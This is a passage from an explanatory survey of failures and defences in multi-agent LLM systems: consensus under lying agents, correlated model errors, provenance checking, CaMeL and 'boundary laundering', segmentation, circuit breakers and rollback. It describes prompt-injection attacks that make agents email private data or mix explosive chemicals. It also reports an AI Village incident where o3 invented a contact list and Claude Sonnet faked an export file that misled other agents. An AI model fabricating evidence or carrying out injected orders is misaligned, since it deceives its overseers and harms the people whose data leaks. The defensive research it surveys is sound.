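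*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) reports a similar failure in scheduling. A professor's agent had to arrange a meeting with several teaching assistants' agents, one of which kept stalling. With one model, the professor's agent often booked the meeting and then cancelled it when the faulty agent objected. With another, it often booked nothing and waited for the professor to decide. The instructions didn't specify how many participants were enough to go ahead, so the faulty agent could disrupt the scheduling with just a plausible excuse, without using a false identity or sending contradictory messages.

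Ordinary software could solve the number task every time, for example by having each agent adopt the median of the posted values. The failures therefore don't contradict the theory, which shows that a reliable procedure exists but not that a prompted model will follow one. Anand and Pappas (2026) supplied part of such a procedure in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. They connected fifteen honest agents, built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, in a full mesh with varying numbers of liars. Before each decision, a filter removed as many of the highest and lowest proposals as there were liars. At the standard setting, groups without the filter agreed in one of ten trials with two liars and three of ten with four. Groups with the filter agreed in all ten trials in both cases.

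The filter also worked when it was set to handle six liars and there were fewer. With no liars, it raised the rate of agreement from 60% to 100%. In that case it left only the middle three of fifteen proposals, so giving every agent the same short list to choose from may account for much of its benefit.

These liars were easy to filter out because they were instructed to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and had no information about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that a liar that stayed within the honest range could evade it. In both number experiments, each liar also had to send the same number to everyone, so the tests left out the two-faced behaviour that makes 3*f* + 1 agents necessary.

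### Filtering answers written in words

W-MSR needs values that agents can sort, and a majority vote needs values that match. Free text provides neither. For example, "The bridge is closed", "the northern route is unsuitable for trucks" and "use the southern road until further notice" may or may not be three votes for the same claim. Gao (2026) notes in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* that open-ended decisions need a validated way to translate statements into positions. A language model used for this translation can make mistakes, and an attacker can choose wording that misleads it.

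The charity could instead have its agents fill in a fixed field with "open", "closed" or "unknown", but then they wouldn't see one another's reasons. Gao tested the effect of leaving out reasons in groups of four agents, all built on a GPT-5.6 or Claude 5.5 model. Each group had to work out how many workers a site needed, and each agent knew one fact that the others lacked. When agents sent explanations with their estimates, 91.7% of groups ended both accurate and in agreement, compared with 3.3% when they sent only the numbers.

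One solution is to keep the text but have agents score it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which evaluator agents score every answer. The system combines their scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority of dishonest evaluators can't move this point arbitrarily far.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts W-MSR's filter. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers and its own. It discards up to *F* answers that scored below its own, starting with the lowest, and uses the rest to revise its answer. The paper's analysis requires an (*F* + 1)-robust network, so that every agent still has at least one neighbour's answer to use after filtering.

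They compared this with an earlier method that relies on each agent's stated confidence, which is a poor basis for trust because a dishonest agent can overstate it. In one test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol solved competition maths problems alongside three adversarial agents that gave poor answers and claimed complete confidence. The majority of honest agents ended up right on 93.3% of problems with the new filter and 10.0% with the confidence-based method.

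However, all four honest agents had solved every problem before they exchanged any messages. A vote among the seven agents at that point would have been right every time, by at least four to three, so even the better method left the group slightly less accurate. Exchanging messages did help when the honest agents had not already solved every problem. In a full mesh of much smaller Qwen models working on a different set of maths problems, the weaker honest agents' accuracy rose from 42% to 55% and the stronger ones' from 68% to 72%.

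Three lying agents out of seven is more than the Byzantine bound allows. But that bound is for guaranteed agreement under any possible attack, and Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, on questions where agents could judge the answers for themselves. They acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong.

### Agreement on a false answer

Byzantine agreement ensures that sound agents reach the same decision, but that decision can still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues stated that their procedure only ensures that all sound processors use the same input. If a faulty radar supplies a meaningless reading, the processors will agree on it, so they recommended having several radars as well as several processors. In the four-agent example, the three sound recipients agreed that the bridge was closed only because a lying road agent had told two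 of them so. Adding more agents that read the same source would not be enough, and the charity would need a second source of information about the bridge.

Filtering can also keep a group from reaching the right answer. Suppose a normal day takes ten drivers, and each of four agents knows about a different extra delivery that needs two more drivers. All four propose 12, but the right number is 18. Some of the estimates in Gao's staffing task were like this, with the right answer outside the range of the agents' first estimates. W-MSR could never reach such an answer, because it keeps sound agents within that range. If one agent learned about all four deliveries and proposed 18, the others would discard its value as extreme, so a filter, like the demand for corroboration in the 5% example, can exclude the one agent that knows something the others don't.

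Gao also measured accuracy and agreement separately in a harder task. Six agents had to notice that two of their facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. None of the agents was faulty. When the agents exchanged only numbers, 15.4% of groups agreed on a wrong answer. When they added explanations, 30.0% of groups reached an accurate median even though their members still disagreed. A test that measured only agreement would have passed the groups that agreed on a wrong answer and failed the groups with an accurate median.

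*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the same danger in groups of agents that approve changes to computer systems. Even if every agent follows the voting rules, signs its vote and tells everyone the same thing, the group may approve a change that breaks a security rule. Suppose a group of seven agents is designed to tolerate two liars and requires five votes to approve a change. If both liars vote for a harmful change, it passes if three honest agents make the same mistake, which is more likely if those agents share a model or a source.

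## Why copies of the same model fail together

A vote protects a group only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose five agents each have an 80% chance of correctly working out whether the north bridge is open, and their errors are independent. At least three of them are right with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 94%

so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 6%. Now suppose that on half of all cases the five behave as one, so that either all are right or all are wrong. Voting achieves nothing in those cases, and the group's accuracy falls to

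½ × 94% + ½ × 80% = 87%

Adding agents can't make up the loss. Even a thousand would be right only 90% of the time, because in half of the cases they would still be no more accurate than one agent. Errors are correlated when several agents tend to make them on the same cases.

### The effective number of opinions

If *n* agents' errors have an average correlation of *r* (0 if they are independent, 1 if the agents always err together), the effective number of independent opinions is

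*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine agents with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent agents. The result can never exceed 1/*r*, so no number of agents with this correlation counts as more than two.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Two estimates with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33 independent estimates, which is why averaging two such estimates of the truck's position reduced the variance only from 4 to 3. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also states that the formula describes the averaging of errors. The formula is only a guide to voting, because the result of a vote also depends on how the errors overlap.

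The table shows how much this matters. Every agent is right 80% of the time, and the correlation between agents is 0.5 in both of the last two columns. In one, the agents act as a single agent on half of the cases. In the other, a third of the questions are misleading. Each agent independently has a 40% chance of getting a misleading question right, and always gets the other questions right.

| Agents | Effective number if *r* = 0.5 | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, agents as one on half of cases | Majority right, a third of questions misleading |
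|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 94% | 87% | 77% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 98% | 89% | 76% |

On misleading questions, a group that votes does worse than a single agent, and a larger group does even worse because it settles on the wrong answer more reliably.

### Separately written programs

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the main trial of a million tests.

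The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Some students made the same mistake without any contact with each other. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle they form, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities. They concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it was useless.

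*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems writing the programs. The 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Most of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for 218 of the 387 average failures. The remaining failures fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on roughly the same 419 tests. A program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18. A random group of three has a 31% chance of including at least two of them, in which case the wrong answer wins the vote on those tests. Voting therefore almost eliminated the failures caused by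 the single bad program but barely reduced the shared ones. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. In the paper's other large comparison, of 349 models, the rate of agreement when both were wrong was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

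Models also share errors when they estimate or judge. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Four other studies from 2026 let us compare effective numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* covers rough numerical estimates. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. In *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations of model and prompt checked product labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses.

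| Study | Opinions combined | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 estimates from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 estimates from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models and 5 weaker open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

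A low effective number makes unanimous agreement weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and people disagreed about many of the sentences. Unanimity was more reliable on questions with clearer answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one of the six, all four gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

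Voting can also do worse than the best member of the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, beat each of its judges despite its low effective number.

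The size of the correlations depends on how researchers measure them. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) attributes much of the apparent pattern in its data to models' preference for certain answer letters, such as "B". In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the average correlation among models from six laboratories fell from 0.43 to 0.21 under revised scoring.

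### Whether stronger models err more alike

On multiple-choice questions, more accurate models share more of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models and found that agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer, and more than 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, and its cause remains unknown.

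Hossain and colleagues' results from September 2026 show the same trend in recent models. The errors of the three leading models had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five weaker open models. The leading models were also more accurate, at 92% compared with 66%. From these figures, two leading models would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, and two weaker ones in about 16%. Stronger models therefore fail together less often overall, but they are less useful for checking each other because when one leading model is wrong, another has about a 60% chance of being wrong too, compared with 47% for the weaker ones.

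In programming, by contrast, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems and found that the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. The strongest models avoided simple mistakes that many weaker models shared, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs. In one exception outside programming, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two best models, Claude and Gemini. Designers therefore need to test whether two strong models err alike on the task at hand.

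### Three sources of joint failure

Agents may fail together because they share a model, input data, or instructions and tools. The table uses the relief charity's agents as an example.

| What the agents share | How they fail together | Whether a different model would help |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All misread the same ambiguous road notice | Yes, if it reads the notice differently |
| Input data | All read the same false database entry | Only if it notices that the entry is implausible |
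| Instructions or tools | All use a route calculator that ignores weight limits | Not if it uses the same calculator |

The programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment shared a specification that didn't make clear which of two ways to measure an angle was correct, and some failed because they used the wrong one.

Shared situational awareness creates the second kind of joint failure, even among agents built on completely different models. Suppose all five agents read the same database entry about the bridge, which is wrong 10% of the time, and each agent independently has a 10% chance of misreading a correct entry. A single agent is right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The five agents' errors have a correlation of 0.47, even though they misread the entry independently. A majority of the five is right 89% of the time, and adding more agents cannot raise this above 90%.

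Good reasoning may not protect an agent from a bad input. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes in a conversation could lead models to wrong answers even on questions they had initially been confident about. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell far more when every agent read the false information than when only one did, which fits the same explanation.

A malicious input is worse because an attacker can design it for the model that the agents share. The attacker can test the text on a separate copy until it works, then place it where every agent will read it. If the text compromises each copy with an independent probability of 80%, it compromises a majority of five 94% of the time, so voting helps the attacker. In the experiments with infected files, most assistants that read one adopted the attacker's goal. A group designed to tolerate one or two Byzantine faults would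 have no guarantee of withstanding an input that succeeds this often.

### Using different models

Replacing copies with different models helps, but much less than making their failures independent would. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that a vote among three programs achieved 27% of the benefit of independent failures when one model wrote all three, and 44% when different models did. With five programs, the figure for different models was still 44%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Kohli also found that rewording the prompt left the effective number of opinions at about 2.2, while asking the models to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.9.

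Models from different developers can still make similar errors. The average error correlation in *SynthAVE* was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Kohli found a much smaller gap, with about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, were the most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel.

Designers can instead measure how different the models are. The most reliable way is to compare their errors on questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a method that needs no answer key. They used file compression to compare pairs of responses, since two responses with patterns in common take up much less space when compressed together than separately. Among 38 models, the most different pairs of models showed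 about half as much above-chance agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was modest once they controlled for ability and similarity of meaning, so the method can help shortlist models but can't certify that they fail independently.

The main drawback of diversity is that it may require using weaker models. Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel of eleven had the highest effective number, 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, no combination of models beat the best single model. But a designer needs trusted answers to find out which model is best, and a group that uses only one model has no other model to check its answers when an attacker finds an input that works on it.

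### Using separate evidence

Using different models does little to reduce the errors caused by a false database entry, but using separate sources helps. If each of the five agents in the earlier calculation reads its own source, and each source is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is right 95% of the time instead of 89%. Three sources divided among the five agents give 92%. Most of the gain therefore requires several independent sources.

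Separate sources cost money and take time, and some facts have only one source. The charity can pay for a second road service or ask drivers what they see, but it can't get five independent accounts of a supplier's private stock.

### Recording answers before discussion

Agents lose some of their independence once they read each other's answers, since they tend to conform. Having each agent record its answer and evidence before reading the others' preserves whatever independence they had. The group can also tell from these records whether five agents who now agree did so from the start or were split three to two before the discussion.

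Evidence on interacting agents indirectly supports this. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one biased agent in a hiring task made others biased, and that the bias remained after the researchers removed the agent. Mixing models did not noticeably reduce this convergence. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) does report a benefit from diversity. Two agents with different models and assigned personas outperformed 16 identical ones, whether they voted or debated.

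In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), choosing the best of several independent attempts at a route-finding problem gave results 5% to 6% better than having agents interact to improve their work. That comparison also depended on scoring each attempt. The charity can score a route by its length, but it can't score a claim about a bridge that way. A direct test would give the same agents the same questions and vary only whether they recorded an answer before reading anyone else's.

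Recording answers before the discussion adds a round of work, and the group still needs the discussion if its members know different things, as in Gao's staffing task. It also doesn't protect the group when the agents have already read the same false entry, because they will all record the same mistake.

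## Checking messages, dividing the network and recovering

Voting can't correct a false entry that all the agents have read, so they need other protections, each of which lowers a different part of the reproduction number. Checking messages makes agents less likely to accept a false claim. Dividing the network and limiting access reduce the number of agents exposed to it. Automatic stops and rollback shorten the time until correction, so an affected agent repeats the claim fewer times.

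These effects multiply, so several modest protections can be enough to contain an error. The six-agent mesh had a reproduction number of 1.5. If checks stop a fifth of false claims and faster correction cuts repetition by a fifth, the reproduction number falls to 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the error tends to die out.

### Checking a message claim by claim

Xie and colleagues built a software layer that intercepts every message between agents without changing the links between them. It relies on provenance, the record of where a claim came from and which agents passed it on. If the road agent writes that the north bridge is closed and the southern road takes three hours, the layer does the following.

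1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the message into claims that the layer can check separately.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with those the layer has already confirmed. It marks a claim green if the confirmed claims imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
3. The layer passes green claims and decides what to do with yellow ones. In Speed mode it forwards them with a tag saying they are uncertain. In Balanced mode it verifies them if they come from a hub, and in Strict mode it verifies them all. To verify a claim, it looks for evidence in a knowledge base and asks GPT-4o-mini to judge.
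4. If any claim is red, the layer returns the whole message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the red claims and forwards any that are still yellow with a warning.

A yellow claim stays unconfirmed however many agents repeat it, which prevents the double counting that makes groups overconfident.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on chain, mesh and star networks with the planted claims from their attack experiments. They compared it with three other defences: agents that review their own messages, a guard called AGrail that evaluates whole messages, and a guard that checks only whether messages follow permitted routes. The table gives averages, and its last two columns cover only runs that produced a usable, uninfected result. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.

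| Defence | No infection in the final output | Usable and uninfected output | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Route guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |
| Provenance layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Provenance layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Provenance layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

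AGrail and the route guard kept most outputs clean, but mainly by stopping the group from finishing its work. The provenance layer removed individual claims and let the rest through. Strict mode used almost three times as many tokens as Speed for a gain of five percentage points.

Xie and colleagues report no final infection in at least 89% of runs, but that figure is the average for the weakest mode, Speed, and some settings did worse. In the star network, when the false claim was presented as company policy, Speed kept only 58.3% of outputs clean. The averages also include attacks that stated the claim plainly, which seldom worked even without a defence. Across the two disguised attacks alone, Speed kept about 86% of outputs clean, compared with about 2% without a defence.

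Detecting false claims helped little once the researchers removed the power to block or return a message. Only 3.1% of outputs were clean in that version, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and the checks still used 35,000 tokens.

The layer seems to slow errors more than stop them. In the star network, Speed cut the fitted adoption probability from 0.42 to 0.07 and the final share of affected agents from 80% to 18%. But the error could still grow under Xie and colleagues' growth condition, because the fitted probability of an agent dropping the claim was zero. A much longer workflow might therefore give the error time to spread.

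### What the checks would miss

The layer can block a claim only if it conflicts with the layer's knowledge base or with claims already confirmed. If neither covers the bridge, the claim that it is closed reaches the route planner with a tag, which helps only if the planner takes it into account. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, so the results may not carry over to work where good references are scarce.

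A false claim that gains confirmed status would be worse than one the layer had never seen. If "the bridge is closed" were wrongly confirmed, the layer would mark the true claim "the bridge is open" as red and send back a false correction. The layer's models can also err. On a small set of human-labelled claims, the comparison model was right 71% of the time, although it wrongly cleared only about 2% of the claims it should have held back. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the defence or tamper with tools, and a layer that reads messages would miss claims passed through a shared file.

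An operator who can't check every channel can check the most important ones. Li and colleagues placed a detector on the 20% of channels they ranked highest, and it prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% on the same number of randomly chosen channels. Ordinary performance was lower, at 93.3% compared with 97.4% for random placement, because monitoring the most heavily used evidence also interfered with it more.

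A record of origin is useful on stored files as well as messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 the OpenAI model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for the list while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A tag showing who had made the file, and from what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real export. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake.

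### Keeping outside data away from sensitive actions

Information-flow control labels data by whether its source is trusted and checks the labels before an agent acts. As *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains, anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. A rule can then stop text on a road-information page from triggering a sensitive action, such as emailing the charity's donor list, however convincing the text is.

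CaMeL, a well-known design of this kind, divides an agent between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes the steps as a short program. A second model reads outside data but can't use tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can check it against a policy before each tool call. If a road notice contains a hidden order to send out the donor list, the agent doesn't follow it, because the planning model wrote the steps before the second model read the notice.

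Protecting every agent this way doesn't protect the group. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the database, a coordinator had the results summarised, and a third sent the message. The researchers had planted an order in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. Neither the database agent nor the coordinator changed its plan, but the coordinator included the summary, with the order inside it, in its instructions to the third agent. That agent treated the instructions as a trusted request and emailed the details to the outsider. The researchers call this "boundary laundering" and prove it is possible in almost any such hierarchy with more than one agent and one untrusted source.

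Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving planner reads. Anything derived from a tool's output must go through the other, as a named value that the planner can use but not see. For example, the planner may read "send this content to this recipient" without seeing the content.

The tests covered five models, with 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successes without protection were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were against GPT-5.5. The attacks were also not adapted to the defence. The strongest argument for multi-CaMeL is therefore its design, which keeps untrusted text out of a planner's instructions.

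Most of the loss in task success comes from protecting the individual agents. On a set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Information-flow control is much less effective against errors. If the route planner's program is written to send trucks down the southern road when the bridge is closed, a false closure notice will still send them south. Untrusted data can affect which planned steps the agents take, but it can't add new ones. The method therefore limits what a compromised source can make agents do, but it doesn't check whether the source's claims are true.

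Labels can also block legitimate work or miss the influence of untrusted text. *APPA* (2026) points out that an agent that has read one untrusted item may be unable to do any sensitive work afterwards, because the label never goes away. It proposes reading such items in a separate branch and setting rules for when the agent may continue. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) notes that a model may reword untrusted text, or let it influence a later choice, without leaving a copy that software can trace. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing methods add substantial running time, a drawback for agents that must act quickly.

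### A hundred agents in ten groups

Dividing a network limits how far an error can travel when the checks fail. Suppose 100 agents all exchange messages with one another, which takes 4,950 links. An operator divides them into ten groups of ten. All agents within a group remain linked, and one agent in each group serves as a gateway, linked to the other nine gateways. The network now has 495 links, and its spectral radius, the measure of connectivity used to calculate the reproduction number, falls from 99 to about 11.5. If an error has a 5% chance of crossing each link, the reproduction number falls from 4.95 to 0.58.

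More credulous agents would still spread the error through their own group, but its spread beyond the group would depend on the gateway. Suppose a false report convinces every agent it reaches, and each gateway checks outgoing reports but releases 20% of false ones and holds back 20% of true ones. The table counts the whole original group as affected.

| Arrangement | False report leaves the group | Agents affected on average | True report leaves the group |
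|---|---|---|---|
| No division | Always | 100 | Always |
| One gateway | 20% | 28 | 80% |
| Three gateways, any of which can release a report | 49% | 54 | 99% |
| Three gateways, two of which must agree | 10% | 19 | 90% |

A single gateway keeps four in five false reports from reaching the other 90 agents, but it also blocks one in five true reports. Blocking a true report matters most when only one agent knows the fact, as in the 5% example. If any of three gateways can release a report, almost all true reports get through, but a false report is more than twice as likely to get through as with one gateway.

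Requiring two of three gateways to agree improves both figures, as long as the gateways make separate mistakes. If all three use the same model and always make the same mistakes, they do no better than one. Use of all three also triples the number of checks per report. If a check takes a minute and ten reports arrive at once, a single gateway releases the last report after ten minutes. Three gateways would take four minutes if they split the reports between them, but they still take ten if each has to check every report.

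Corrections face the same delays and losses. If the gateways also check incoming reports, a false report gets from one group to another only 4% of the time, but a true one gets through only 64% of the time. A group that wrongly believes the bridge is closed might therefore never hear from another group's agent that its driver has just crossed it.

An attacker who compromises one agent at random has a 10% chance of hitting a gateway if the group has only one, and a 30% chance if it has three. If any gateway can release a report alone, compromising one is enough to reach all the other groups. If two of the three must agree, the attacker also needs at least one of the other two to make a mistake, which happens 36% of the time.

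A single gateway can also cut off its group if it fails. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, groups with only one path to the deciding agent nearly always failed when messages went wrong. None of the figures in the table holds if agents in different groups can open the same files, because the groups are then not actually separated.

### Limiting what each agent can reach

Least access means giving each agent only the data and tools its work requires. This reduces what a compromised agent can read and change. *AgentSafe* (Mao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) assigns a security level to every agent and stores each agent's memories in separate compartments by level. It also checks the sender's identity and puts suspect messages in a junk compartment.

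They tested it with six agents and one attacker. Against attacks meant to confuse the agents about permissions, the defence succeeded 86% of the time after five turns of conversation and 83% after fifty, compared with 50% and 55% without it. When the attacker impersonated others, the defence's success rate fell from 77% after five turns to 46% after fifty. That was still better than having no defence, but a short test would have overstated the protection.

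AgentSafe lets an agent send messages only to agents at or below its own level. This keeps a low-level agent from corrupting a more powerful one, but it also prevents a low-level agent that talks to drivers from telling the route planner that the bridge is open. Narrow access can also hide a task's harmful purpose from the agents working on it, as happened with the specialists in Hagag and colleagues' browser tests.

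Two military cases show that sharing access too widely can expose information, but they do not concern the spread of an error from one party to the next.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies tried to share more information. The State Department placed diplomatic cables in a database called Net-Centric Diplomacy, which people outside the department could search through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 cables and gave them to WikiLeaks. The Washington Post reported in December 2010 that the database could not detect unauthorised downloading by users outside the department. Manning had permission to read cables, so a rule about who could log in would not have stopped the leak, though a limit on how many one person could copy might have. Patrick Kennedy, the State Department's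 under secretary for management, told a Senate committee in March 2011 that the department had cut off access to the database from SIPRNet. This closed that route to future leakers, but also to honest users.

The second case concerns the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, a system that Anduril, Palantir and other companies are building to give commanders a shared picture. In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, described an early prototype as a "very high risk" in an internal memo. Reuters reported on the memo that October, saying that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need. Chiulli also wrote that the Army could not see what users were doing. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, replied that the memo was part of the normal process of finding and fixing weaknesses, and Army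 officials told Breaking Defense that they had since dealt with the problems. The memo did not report that anyone had misused the system.

Records of who has read what also help with errors, though neither case involved an error. An operator who doesn't know which agents have read a false entry can't tell them it is false.

### Stopping an agent automatically

An automatic stop, or circuit breaker, suspends an agent or a channel after abnormal behaviour, such as a burst of messages or an unusual number of downloads. It has to act early because cascades grow quickly. If the number of affected agents starts at one and doubles every minute, a stop after three minutes leaves eight affected and a stop after six leaves 64.

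A sensitive stop will often interrupt honest work. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, at least one false alarm will occur on 63% of days. Attackers can also stay just below the limit that triggers the stop, or provoke an honest agent into exceeding it. A mistaken stop does less damage if it only holds the agent's outgoing messages for review than if it shuts the agent down.

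Stopping an agent may not stop the sub-agents it has created. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a coordinator should also shut down its sub-agents. As a backup, they suggest time limits after which agents stop by themselves and caps on how many can run at once.

### Removing an error and everything built on it

A false claim is hard to correct by argument once other work depends on it. Rollback instead restores the agents' memories and shared records from a copy saved before the claim arrived.

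Suppose the charity saves a copy every hour. The false closure enters at 10:20 and someone notices it just after noon. The copies from 11:00 and 12:00 already contain the closure, so the charity has to restore the 10:00 copy and lose two hours of correct work. If an attacker's instruction has been in memory unnoticed for a week, every copy from that week is suspect.

A record of where each piece of information came from lets the charity make a more selective repair. Starting with the closure, it can find the southern route that an agent derived from it, the three bookings based on that route, and the update that told staff to expect delays. It can then remove the closure and all of these while keeping the morning's stock count. The record may miss agents that relied on the closure without mentioning it, which would leave the repair incomplete. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent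 System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that rollback is much harder when agents share memory than when one works alone.

The charity first has to block the bad source and stop the affected agents. Otherwise, they could reinfect the restored agents. It can then restore or clean the records, obtain the correct fact from an unaffected source and restart the agents. These steps won't recall a truck that has already left, so someone also has to phone the driver.

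Zhou and colleagues tested a group of agents that made a fresh observation when a check found that a message was incomplete or referred to the wrong item. This raised success from 56% to 100% for incomplete messages and from 50% to 100% for those that referred to the wrong item. Resending the bad evidence did not help, and fresh observations failed when the same fault corrupted them too and no other path remained. Asking for new evidence only when a check failed, instead of every time, reduced the number of requests by about 13% to 15% in runs without faults.

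A group of agents can reach a correct final result and still have bad evidence in its records. In one of their tests, groups with an extra path to the evidence completed every task despite the faults, but in 97% of those runs an agent had accepted bad evidence. If such a group keeps its shared memory for the next task, the bad evidence stays in it.

### When defences make agents less cooperative

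Defences that make agents suspicious can also stop them from helping one another. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent a malicious message meant to make the group mix chemicals that would explode, and counted how often the group avoided the explosion. Separately, they gave agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

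They tried two kinds of defence: a general safety instruction and what they call a vaccine, a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious message. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the message from spreading.

| Defence | Explosion avoided | Harmless requests accepted |
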